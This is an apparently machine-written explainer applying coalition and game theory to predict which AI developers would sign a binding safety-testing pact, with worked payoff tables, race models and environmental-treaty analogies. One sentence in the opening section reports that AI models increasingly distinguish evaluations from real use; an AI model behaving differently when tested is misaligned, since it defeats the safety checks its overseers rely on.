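# Which AI developers would sign a binding safety-testing pact, and when the result is efficient

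## What a safety-testing pact is and what has to be predicted

A safety-testing pact is an agreement among some or all AI developers to test their models to a set standard. Developers here are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Each company already tests its models to a standard it wrote itself. A pact would hold several competitors to the same standard, and each developer's reasons for signing would depend on which others signed. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, provides methods for predicting which developers would sign and for judging the result.

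### What testing involves and what a pact could require

Before a release, a developer's testers run capability evaluations, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They also do red-teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to get past the model's safeguards. What the developer does with the results depends on its safety framework, a document that sets out its plan for managing severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated such a document in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. These frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments, which require the developer to add certain safeguards before going on if the tests find a given capability. Some also commit the developer to halting release or development. Under version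 1.1 of Meta's framework, the company does not release a model that reaches the "high" risk tier, and it stops developing one that reaches "critical".

Good tests take time and can still be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) gave an example when it revised its safety policy in February. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about the risk, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from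 real use.

A pact could begin with a shared set of tests that every signatory runs before release. Developers have some experience with this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists jointly developing and running standard evaluations as one way developers can work together, and cites a pilot exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI.

A more demanding pact would bring in outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors who check a developer's safety claims with secure access to non-public material, such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more and rely less on the company's statements.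 The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so a pact cannot yet rely on audits to do so.

The most burdensome clause requires a halt. If a signatory's model failed a test, the signatory would have to hold back the release, or stop training, until it had fixed the problem. How much this harms the signatory depends on what its competitors are free to do in the meantime.

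### Binding pacts and pledges

A pact is binding if an outside party enforces it, so that a signatory cannot gain by breaking it. A court could do this by awarding damages larger than the profit from a breach. A regulator could do it by keeping untested models off the market. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) mentions a similar rule in the European Union, where manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell their electronics.

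A pledge is a stated commitment that no outside body enforces. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a pledge because it has no legal weight, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Developers' own safety frameworks are mostly pledges too, and some depend openly on what rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to confirm first that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But if it has strong evidence that all competitors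 with comparably capable models have made a strong case for safety, it promises to match their safety measures and to delay its own models until it can.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they leave much to the companies' judgement. But they support the assumption behind the whole analysis, that one developer's safety effort depends on the effort it expects from others.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that agreements without reliable enforcement collapse under competitive pressure. But the *International AI Safety Report* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, so some promises survive without a penalty. Most of the theory starts by assuming that the pact is binding and covers only who would join, which is already hard to predict.

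### Why a developer wants its rivals to test

A developer has selfish reasons to test, because customers avoid products that fail and accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and a bad name. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that these incentives exist but argue that they are not enough. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and part of the harm from an accident falls on people who never bought the product. The developer pays for all the staff and computing power its testing requires and, more importantly, has to release its product later, which matters if the first company to market keeps an advantage.

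Some of the benefit of a developer's safety testing goes to its competitors, because an accident at one company can damage public trust in all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own private regulator. A developer therefore gains when its rivals test, and gains more if the testing also slows them down.

An example with two developers, A and B, shows the consequence. Suppose, using invented figures, that thorough testing costs the developer that does it $3 billion and saves each of the two developers $2 billion in expected losses from accidents. If both test, each saves $4 billion and pays $3 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. If neither tests, neither gains anything. If only A tests, A loses $1 billion and B gains $2 billion. B is then free riding, which means it benefits from somebody else's effort without sharing the cost.

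If B tests, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by not testing. If B does not test, A gets minus 1 by testing and 0 by not testing. A does better by not testing in either case, and the same is true for B, so neither tests. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

The outcome is also inefficient for the two developers. An outcome is efficient if it gives the largest total payoff to a named set of people. If we count only the developers, the efficient outcome is for both to test, which gives a total of 2, compared with 0 when neither does. Counting other people can change which outcome is efficient. Bystanders whom an accident would harm strengthen the case for testing, while customers who would have to wait for a useful product are a reason to limit it.

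A binding pact solves the problem for A and B. Each commits to testing on condition that the other does the same. Each gets 1 with the pact and 0 without it, so both sign. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, a survey of the theory of how groups form, note that two players who can make binding agreements will always cooperate fully if that leaves both better off.

With a third developer, C, this guarantee disappears. Testing still costs each developer 3, and each round saves 2 for each of the three. If A and B sign a pact without C, they each save 4 and pay 3, for a net gain of 1, while C gains 4 and pays nothing. If C joined, each developer would save 6 and pay 3, for a net gain of 3, so C does better by staying out. If A left, B would have no reason to test alone, everyone would fall back to 0, and A would lose its gain of 1. The pact between A and B is therefore stable, meaning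 that no developer gains by joining or leaving, but the total gain is 6, compared with 9 under a pact of all three. Two developers never have this problem, because if one refuses to sign, there is no pact for it to benefit from.

A group like A and B is a coalition, which Ray and Vohra define as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while dealing noncooperatively with everyone else. An agreement signed by all developers is a full pact, known in the literature as the grand coalition, and one that leaves out at least one developer is a partial pact.

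The example depends on testing being expensive, since each developer would test without a pact if it cost less than 2. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may be worth little in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research, and they present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

Developers may also restrain one another without signing anything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, under the threat of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high the leading firm pauses, purely out of self-interest, to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can arise. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide what they have built, which suggests that auditors could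 be useful even to well-meaning developers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less hopeful result. In this model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. With illustrative figures, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three would lengthen this to 69 months. When a single lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. The two papers differ mainly in whether a firm can respond to its rival's moves as they happen. Both are about speed, and testing is only one of the things that slow a developer down.

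### Two traditions for predicting who signs

The first tradition is noncooperative bargaining. The analyst specifies who may propose a pact, to whom, in what order the others answer, and what follows a refusal, then predicts an equilibrium of that game. Ray and Vohra give the example of firms discussing a cartel, where a firm considering staying out has to predict whether the rest would form a smaller cartel without it. C has to make the same kind of prediction. If A and B will sign regardless, C refuses, because it gets 4 by staying out and 3 by joining. If the talks would collapse without C, it joins, because it would otherwise get 0. The prediction can therefore depend on a rule of procedure, which is a problem when nobody knows what procedure real developers would follow.

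Cooperative game theory leaves out the procedure and identifies the divisions of the gains that no group of players would reject. A group rejects a division if its members could do better by themselves. The full pact of A, B and C yields 9, which the developers could share unevenly through transfers, meaning payments in money or in kind that secure a developer's agreement. Giving 5 to C and 2 each to A and B would leave all three better off than under the partial pact. But A or B could then threaten to be the one who stays out, and 9 is not enough to give all three developers 4. The method also does not determine what C can get by itself. C gets 4 if A and B keep their pact and 0 if they drop it, so the analyst has to assume one or the other.

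Both problems come from spillovers, the gains or losses that one group's agreement causes to developers outside it. Safety testing has spillovers almost by definition. Ray and Vohra conclude that when there are spillovers, well-informed people who are free to make any binding contract may not reach an efficient result, contrary to what many economists have presumed. If agreements are permanent, inefficient outcomes are common enough to be a normal feature of the theory. Being free to renegotiate can restore efficiency where there are no spillovers, but not in general.

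Most of this theory comes from industrial economics, where the groups are cartels and research ventures, and from the study of environmental treaties, where countries free ride on each other's pollution cuts. Little of it was developed for AI. The treaty literature is still growing, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites work on self-enforcing treaties going back to 1994.

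Few papers model agreements between AI developers directly, and those that do tend to model pairs. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), pairs of developers can commit to act safely and face punishment if they then act unsafely. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) also uses deals between pairs, and finds that direct cooperation is not worthwhile for participants at the current equilibrium. Models of pairs cannot show how a third developer free rides on a pact between two others. For larger groups, the analyst has to use results from research on treaties and cartels and check whether their assumptions fit AI developers.

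### The two questions and the steps of the analysis

There are two things to predict: which developers sign, and whether the outcome is efficient. An answer to the first does not settle the second, since even a full pact may set its standard too low or too high. The analysis takes these steps:

1. Write down what each developer gains and loses from its own testing and from its rivals' testing.
2. Choose the rules of joining: either anyone may join or leave, or the developers bargain over membership.
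3. Compute the stable pact, and check whether it would grow or break up.
4. Adjust the prediction for enforcement that is uncertain or absent.
5. Judge whether the outcome is efficient, and for whom.
6. Choose terms that would bring more developers in.
7. Compare the predictions with pacts that developers have signed.

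## Writing down what each developer gains from testing

In the example with three developers, C's payoff from staying out depended on whether A and B kept their pact. To predict C's decision, an analyst therefore has to write down C's payoff for each way A and B might organise themselves.

### A payoff for every arrangement of the developers

Economists call a complete list of who has signed with whom a coalition structure. A developer that has signed with no other counts as a group of one. A, B and C have five possible coalition structures: all three alone, any of the three pairs with the remaining developer alone, or the full pact. A partition function gives what each group gets in each coalition structure. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N-person games in partition function form*, introduced it as a generalisation of the characteristic function, an older tool from John von Neumann and Oskar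 Morgenstern that gives each group one figure regardless of what everyone else does.

The characteristic function is simpler, and it is adequate when groups do not affect one another. When they do, the analyst can calculate it only by assuming how outsiders would behave, for instance that they would do whatever hurts the group most. In their survey, Ray and Vohra call these assumptions "heroic" and advise against them. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, point out that the characteristic function also omits outsiders' payoffs, which a developer needs to know to decide whether to stay out.

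To build a partition function, the analyst picks one coalition structure and lets each group choose its members' actions in those members' interest, taking the other groups' actions as given. The analyst then looks for a set of choices that no group wants to change, records the payoffs, and repeats the process for each of the other coalition structures. The resulting function includes a prediction about how groups compete once they exist, but not about which groups will form.

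### An example with six developers

In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) work through a case, simple enough to compute by hand, in which regions control pollution. If we replace the regions with six identical developers and pollution control with safety testing, the case becomes a small model of a testing pact. The paper is not about AI, so its results apply only to the extent that testing resembles pollution control.

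A developer's testing level, z, is the amount of safety testing it does. Each unit of testing gives each of the six developers, including the one doing the testing, a benefit of 1. That developer alone bears the cost, z²/2, which rises faster than the amount of testing. The first unit costs 0.5, the second 1.5 and the third 2.5.

A lone developer counts only its own benefit. Testing at level z gives it a benefit of z at a cost of z²/2, so it chooses z = 1, where the difference is largest. A group of s developers with a binding pact counts the benefit to all its members, so a unit of testing by any member is worth s to the group. For each member, the group chooses the z that maximises sz − z²/2. The marginal benefit is s and the marginal cost is z, so the best level is z = s.

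Each of the s members tests at level s, which makes s² units for the whole group. Every developer benefits from all the testing that all groups do, but pays only for its own. A member of a group of size s therefore gets:

**payoff = (sum of the squared sizes of all groups) − s²/2**

Without a pact, each of the six developers is its own group. The squared group sizes add up to 6, and subtracting the 0.5 that each developer pays leaves it with 5.5. Under a full pact, all six form one group. The squared group size is 36, and subtracting the 18 that each developer pays leaves it with 18. The total for the six developers therefore rises from 33 to 108.

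The formula also shows how much a group's payoff depends on outsiders. Suppose two developers have signed a pact with each other. They test at level 2 whatever the other four do, but their payoffs vary widely:

| Groups among the other four developers | Total testing by all six | Payoff to each member of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Four alone | 8 | 6 |
| One pair, two alone | 10 | 8 |
| Two pairs | 12 | 10 |
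| A group of three, one alone | 14 | 12 |
| A group of four | 20 | 18 |

In the last row, each member of the pair gets as much as it would under a full pact but tests at a third of the level.

A characteristic function would replace these five figures with one. Under the worst-case assumption, the other four would do no testing, and each member of the pair would get 4 − 2 = 2. Ray and Vohra object that this is an unreasonable forecast of what outsiders would do in their own interest. In the example, even a developer with no partners tests at level 1. The mistake matters most for a developer considering leaving a full pact. Under the worst-case assumption, it would get 0.5 by leaving, far below the 18 it gets by staying. But if the other five kept their pact, it would get 25 + 1 − 0.5 = 25.5 by leaving.

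Two simplifications keep the arithmetic short. First, the six developers are identical, although real ones have different stakes. Second, the benefits of testing add up, so a group's best testing level doesn't depend on how much outsiders test. Real developers probably do respond to one another, as some of their safety frameworks suggest.

### How delay, certificates and shared accidents change the spillover

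The example treats testing as a pure public good, meaning that it is available to everyone and one user's benefit leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues examine the case for viewing AI safety as a whole this way.

Eyckmans and Finus call spillovers positive if a coalition's growth never harms an outsider and helps at least one, and negative if it never helps an outsider and harms at least one. In the example, spillovers are always positive. When a lone developer joins a group of s, the testing by those developers rises from s² + 1 to (s + 1)², an increase of 2s, and each remaining outsider gains 2s without doing any more testing. In research on treaties, cartels and customs unions, positive spillovers tend to produce free riding and small stable coalitions. Negative spillovers typically lead to the full coalition, because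 outsiders want to join.

Which situation developers are in depends on effects that the basic example omits, such as delay. Testing holds up a release, and some customers buy from a rival in the meantime. Suppose each unit of testing costs the tester 0.5 in sales and each of its five rivals gains 0.1. A lone developer now tests at only 0.5. A pact of five tests at 4.9, because it still loses some sales to the outsider. A full pact tests at 6 as before, because every sale one member loses goes to another member. Delay makes the full pact more valuable compared with no pact, but it also raises the payoff of a lone outsider facing a pact of five to about 27.1.

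*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that almost isolate this competitive effect. Two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5, and the player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units of the experiment's currency. Whatever a player chooses, they also earn 0.4 more in a round if the opponent chooses safe development. Only a player who wins or ties risks a setback, so the opponent's caution helps by slowing the opponent down, not by preventing a shared disaster.

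A certificate could have the opposite effect, taking sales from outsiders if customers prefer models from developers that have signed. In Blomquist and colleagues' classification, a benefit that providers can withhold from non-members but that members do not use up is a club good. Suppose each signatory takes sales worth 5 from each outsider. When the first two developers sign, each outsider gains 2 from the extra testing and loses 10 in sales. A third signature brings each remaining outsider a further net loss of 1. But the fourth brings those still outside a net gain of 1, and the fifth a net gain of 3, because the testing benefit from each new signature grows with the size of the pact. The spillover from a new signature is negative for small pacts and positive for large ones, so this case fits neither of the standard definitions.

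The certificate can change a developer's decision even when its effect is much too small to change the sign of the spillover. If each signatory took only 1.5 from each outsider, a lone outsider facing a pact of five would lose 7.5 and be left with 18, the same as it would get by joining.

Customers may reward safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident. It also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophic risks. A certificate for everyday reliability might therefore attract customers, but a pact would probably concern catastrophic risk, and a certificate for that might attract few.

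The last effect is the harm that one developer's accident does to the others, which is the source of the spillover. The example assumes that testing protects rivals as much as it protects the tester. If rivals got only a quarter of the tester's benefit, a developer acting alone would still test at 1, but a full pact would test at 2.25 instead of 6, so signing would matter much less. If an accident sent the developer's customers to its rivals and did those rivals no harm, the spillover from testing would be negative.

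The table compares these variations. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Each developer, no pact | Each developer, full pact | Lone outsider facing a pact of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5.5 | 18 | 25.5 |
| Delay passes 0.1 per unit of testing to each rival | 2.9 | 18 | 27.1 |
| Each signatory takes 5 from each outsider | 5.5 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Rivals get a quarter of the tester's benefit | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

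### How models of AI races write payoffs

Models designed for AI start from a race to be first, in which safety slows a competitor down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is an early example. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

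A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies these payoffs to firms and suggests that e might be below 1 for them because being first may not be a great advantage, or because a disaster may damage a wider economy that they depend on.

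Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team wins with probability 1/n, and disaster is then ε more likely, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), which is the equilibrium as long as it is below 1. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers the chance for five teams to 60%.

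If the two teams in the race learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A pact that made developers share test results might reveal this information, though in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress undermines restraint.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no pacts, so it gives a partition function's values only for the case where every team acts alone. If both teams instead joined a full pact and committed to complete safety, each would still win half the time, and with e = 1 its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

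Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the fixed capabilities with a budget. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows arrival. Their main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

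When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in her university's account (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always speed up AGI's expected arrival. Below the same critical number, they can also make the race safer, because some of the money goes to safety, but above it they increase the risk.

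*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a more pessimistic payoff. The catastrophe hits every player equally, whoever deploys first, so it does not affect the choice between deploying now and waiting, and making it worse does not deter the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse catastrophe does deter racing, because a team that wins by cutting safety puts its own prize at risk.

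Gan separates two reasons for racing: a lab that speeds up improves its odds of taking a commercial prize from its rivals, and part of the added danger falls on others. In the main calibration, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, the danger to other labs for 0.5, and ordinary impatience for the rest. These figures are illustrative, and competition matters less when the assumed risk of catastrophe is lower.

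The race models also make different predictions about how outsiders respond to restraint. The six-developer example assumes they don't respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value, and speed up if it is worth less. If outsiders speed up, a partial pact would lose some of its benefit.

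### What to measure, and what a wrong payoff does to the prediction

Accidents offer some evidence on the spillover. After a publicised failure at one developer, an analyst could check whether its rivals also lost contracts and faced new rules, or whether they gained its customers. Release dates could show the cost of delay if two developers released comparable models some weeks apart and the later one lost sales as a result. To estimate the value of certificates, the analyst could check whether companies and governments require outside audits and whether they pay more for a model that has passed one.

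The cost of testing is hard to measure because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also advance a model's capabilities. Counting all such work as a cost of the pact would make signing look more expensive than it is. Developers' motives are also hard to infer from their behaviour. Gan shows that the share of computing power labs put into research could reflect either a large prize that depends weakly on speed or a smaller one that depends strongly on it.

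An analyst who gets the sign of the spillover wrong may predict free riding when outsiders would be eager to join. Getting the size wrong can be almost as misleading. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, a study of firms that pool their research, finds that when spillovers are high, the full coalition is best for society but rarely an equilibrium. If safety testing is similar, a full pact is hardest to get when it would do the most good.

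Developers also choose how fast to advance capabilities, so an analyst who held speed fixed would overstate what a testing pact achieves. When Gan raises every lab's safety effort from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, it would fall to about 4%.

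The order of the payoffs may be in doubt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its advocates suppose, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, some developers would hold back without a pact, and a model in which they all race without one would overstate the pact's effect.

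## Predicting who signs when anyone may join or leave

After writing down the payoffs, the analyst must choose the rules for joining. The simplest rules allow a single pact, which each developer may sign or refuse.

### Two conditions for a stable pact

A pact is internally stable if no signatory would gain by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In both cases, the developer assumes that no other developer will join or leave. A pact is stable if it meets both conditions.

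d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, introduced these conditions to study cartels. In their model, some of the identical firms in an industry form a cartel and set the price, and the others sell as much as they like at that price. The cartel keeps the price up by restricting its members' output. Outsiders enjoy the same price without restricting theirs, so they always earn more than members. The paper recalls a remark by the economist George Stigler that firms will give the promoter of a merger almost any encouragement except taking part.

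A cartel can survive even when firms outside it earn higher profits, because a firm that leaves lowers the price and may end up earning less. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. When the process stops, no outside firm gains by joining, and no member gains by leaving because the last firm to join would lose by leaving and all the firms are identical. The argument also works for identical developers, although the process may stop at a single developer, which is not a pact. If there are so many firms that none affects the price alone, no cartel is stable.

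*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) applied the test to treaties and found that stable coalitions exist but few countries join them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource, and found the same in a second model, where the countries interact repeatedly.

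These results are about countries, and the work on AI agreements is mostly about a different kind of stability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, examines which type of agreement would give the first side to defect the smallest advantage in the race, once two sides have already agreed to slow down. It does not predict which of several developers would sign. But the treaty models have been applied to a new field before. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) uses one to study agreements on reducing space debris.

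Asking whether a signatory would leave a binding pact means asking whether it would have done better not to sign, given who else did. This reading comes from the two-stage model in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008). Countries first choose whether to sign, and those that sign are then committed to staying and complying. The same reading works for a pact that a court or regulator enforces.

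### Six identical developers

In the running example, testing at level z costs z²/2. If s of the n developers sign, each signatory tests at s and each outsider at 1, so the payoffs are:

**signatory's payoff = s²/2 + n − s**

**outsider's payoff = s² + n − s − 1/2**

For six developers, this gives:

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Signatory's gain from leaving | Outsider's gain from joining |
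|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 1.5 | −4 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 4 | −7.5 |
| 6 | 18 | none outside | 7.5 | none outside |

No pact of more than three is stable. A signatory that leaves a pact of s developers cuts its own testing from s to 1, which saves it (s² − 1)/2. But each of the s − 1 developers left in the pact also tests one unit less, because the group now has one member fewer to benefit. Total testing falls by 2(s − 1), and the leaver loses that much in benefits. Its net gain is therefore:

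**gain from leaving = (s² − 1)/2 − 2(s − 1) = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2**

This is zero at s = 3 and positive for every larger pact. The saving grows with the square of the pact's size, while the loss grows only in proportion to it, so a large pact cannot discourage leaving. The result does not depend on n, the total number of developers. With only three developers, all of them would sign. With 12, at most three would sign, and each of the three would get 13.5, compared with 11.5 if nobody signed and 72 if everybody did.

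Pacts of two and three are both stable because, once two developers have signed, a third gets 7.5 whether it joins or not. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, has the same tie in an example with ten countries and the same payoffs multiplied by 400. When two countries sign, they earn 4,000 each and the outsiders earn 4,600 each. A third country would also get 4,600 by signing, but a fourth would get 5,600 by signing and 6,200 by staying out. Barrett assumes that a country signs when it is indifferent, so he predicts three signatories.

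The number three depends on the form of the payoffs, and the FAO report compares four forms. The stable number of signatories is two if abatement costs rise in a different way, and zero if benefits diminish and the cost per unit is constant. If benefits diminish and costs rise, it can be anything from zero to all the countries. An analyst should therefore read "three" as "few", unless there is good reason to think that testing costs rise as they do in the example.

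Within that family of payoffs, the result holds under some changes that matter for AI. If testing also shifts sales to rivals, as in the earlier variation with delay, the largest stable pact still has three members, who get about 5.3 each while outsiders get 10.1. The largest stable pact also has three members if there is no delay and rivals receive only a quarter of the tester's benefit.

The assumption that the other members stay matters much more. A developer in the full pact expects 18 from staying. It expects 25.5 from leaving if the other five would keep the pact going, so it leaves, but only 5.5 if the pact would collapse, so it stays. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* traces much of the disagreement between the pessimistic and optimistic branches of the treaty literature to this assumption. The pessimists assume that the remaining members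 carry on, while the optimists assume that one departure ends the agreement.

### Small pacts where cooperation would gain most

Barrett also found that large treaties can be stable, but only when they achieve little. This result comes from a version of the model in which signatories set their effort first, knowing that outsiders will respond to it. Moving first would make no difference in the six-developer example, because an outsider tests at 1 whatever the pact does. It matters if extra testing brings less benefit as total testing rises, since outsiders then test less when the pact tests more.

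Suppose that six identical developers would each gain 100 from complete protection, which requires a total of 1 unit of testing. Each developer's benefit from total testing of Q is 200Q − 100Q², so the first tests help most. Testing at level q costs a developer 1,000q² in the high-cost case and 10q² in the low-cost case. The signatories announce their testing level before the other developers choose theirs. The figures are illustrative.

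| | Costly testing | Cheap testing |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's payoff with no pact | 57.0 | 99.70 |
| Each developer's payoff under a full pact | 78.3 | 99.72 |
| Number of signatories in the stable pact | 3 | 6 |
| Signatory's payoff in the stable pact | 61.4 | 99.72 |
| Outsider's payoff in the stable pact | 72.3 | none outside |

When testing is costly, a full pact would raise each developer's payoff by about 21, but only three of the six sign. All six sign when testing is cheap, but each gains only 0.02 because they would have done almost the same amount of testing without the pact.

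In the cheap case, each of the six developers stays in the pact because the other five would test less if it left. Those five would each test at 0.13, below the 0.16 they would choose with no pact, because they know the sixth would make up much of the difference by testing at 0.30. If the pact and the outsiders chose their testing levels at the same time, the threat of reduced testing would disappear, and not even two developers would sign in either case.

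Later work has disputed how large such a pact can be. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis argued in 2006 that Barrett's large coalitions require some countries to cut more pollution than they emit. They found that a stable coalition has at most four members if emissions have to stay above zero. In the same year, Rubio and Ulph found that larger coalitions can be stable when countries emit nothing.

The objection may also apply to AI. In the cheap case, the lone outsider tests at 0.30, although a sixth of the total, about 0.17, would remove its share of the risk. That is possible if its tests and methods also make other developers' models safer. If testing makes only the tester's own models safer, the outsider cannot make up for the testing that the pact leaves undone.

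The more recent *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, treats emissions and abatement as separate choices. Cheaper abatement makes outsiders respond more strongly, which gives the coalition more power as first mover and allows it to grow. But when abatement is that cheap, countries would choose nearly the same targets on their own. The paper's results therefore differ from Barrett's on coalition size, but they support the conclusion that moving first does not produce a large pact that also achieves much.

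Many countries accepted strict obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the last chapter of the FAO report, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett argues that the treaty still fits the theory. The United States government estimated in 1988 that taking part would bring the country benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion, and that acting alone would bring $1,373 billion at the same cost. The treaty may therefore have added little to what countries would have done without it. Other readings are possible, because the protocol also banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside it and paid developing countries to comply.

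The theory suggests that which AI developers sign depends on what the pact requires. Every developer might sign a pact that requires only quick tests they all already run, but a long list of signatures would then be weak evidence that the pact had changed anything. A clause that stops a release for months is closer to the costly case, where developers gain more by free riding.

### Developers with different stakes

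If developers are identical, the analyst can predict how many will sign but not which ones. Six developers can form 20 different groups of three signatories, and each developer would rather be one of the three that don't sign. The FAO report notes that it is not obvious how identical countries would reach the equilibrium, and suggests that differences between them help, since some have more to gain from signing.

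Let a developer's stake be the benefit it gets from one unit of testing. A company with a large business to lose after an accident might have a high stake. Suppose one developer has a stake of 3, two others have stakes of 1, and testing costs are the same as before. Each unit of testing gives a pact's members a total benefit equal to the sum of their stakes, so each member tests at that level. In a full pact, each developer tests at 5, while the high-stake developer alone tests at 3.

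| Who has signed | High-stake developer | First low-stake developer | Second low-stake developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both low-stake developers | 16.5 | 5 | 5 |
| The high-stake developer and the first low-stake one | 19 | 1 | 8.5 |
| All three | 32.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without transfers, the two low-stake developers gain by signing together, since each gets 5 instead of 4.5. They do not want the high-stake developer to join, because that would raise the testing level from 2 to 5 and make them pay for tests that mostly benefit the high-stake developer. Each would then get 2.5, but could get 8.5 by leaving.

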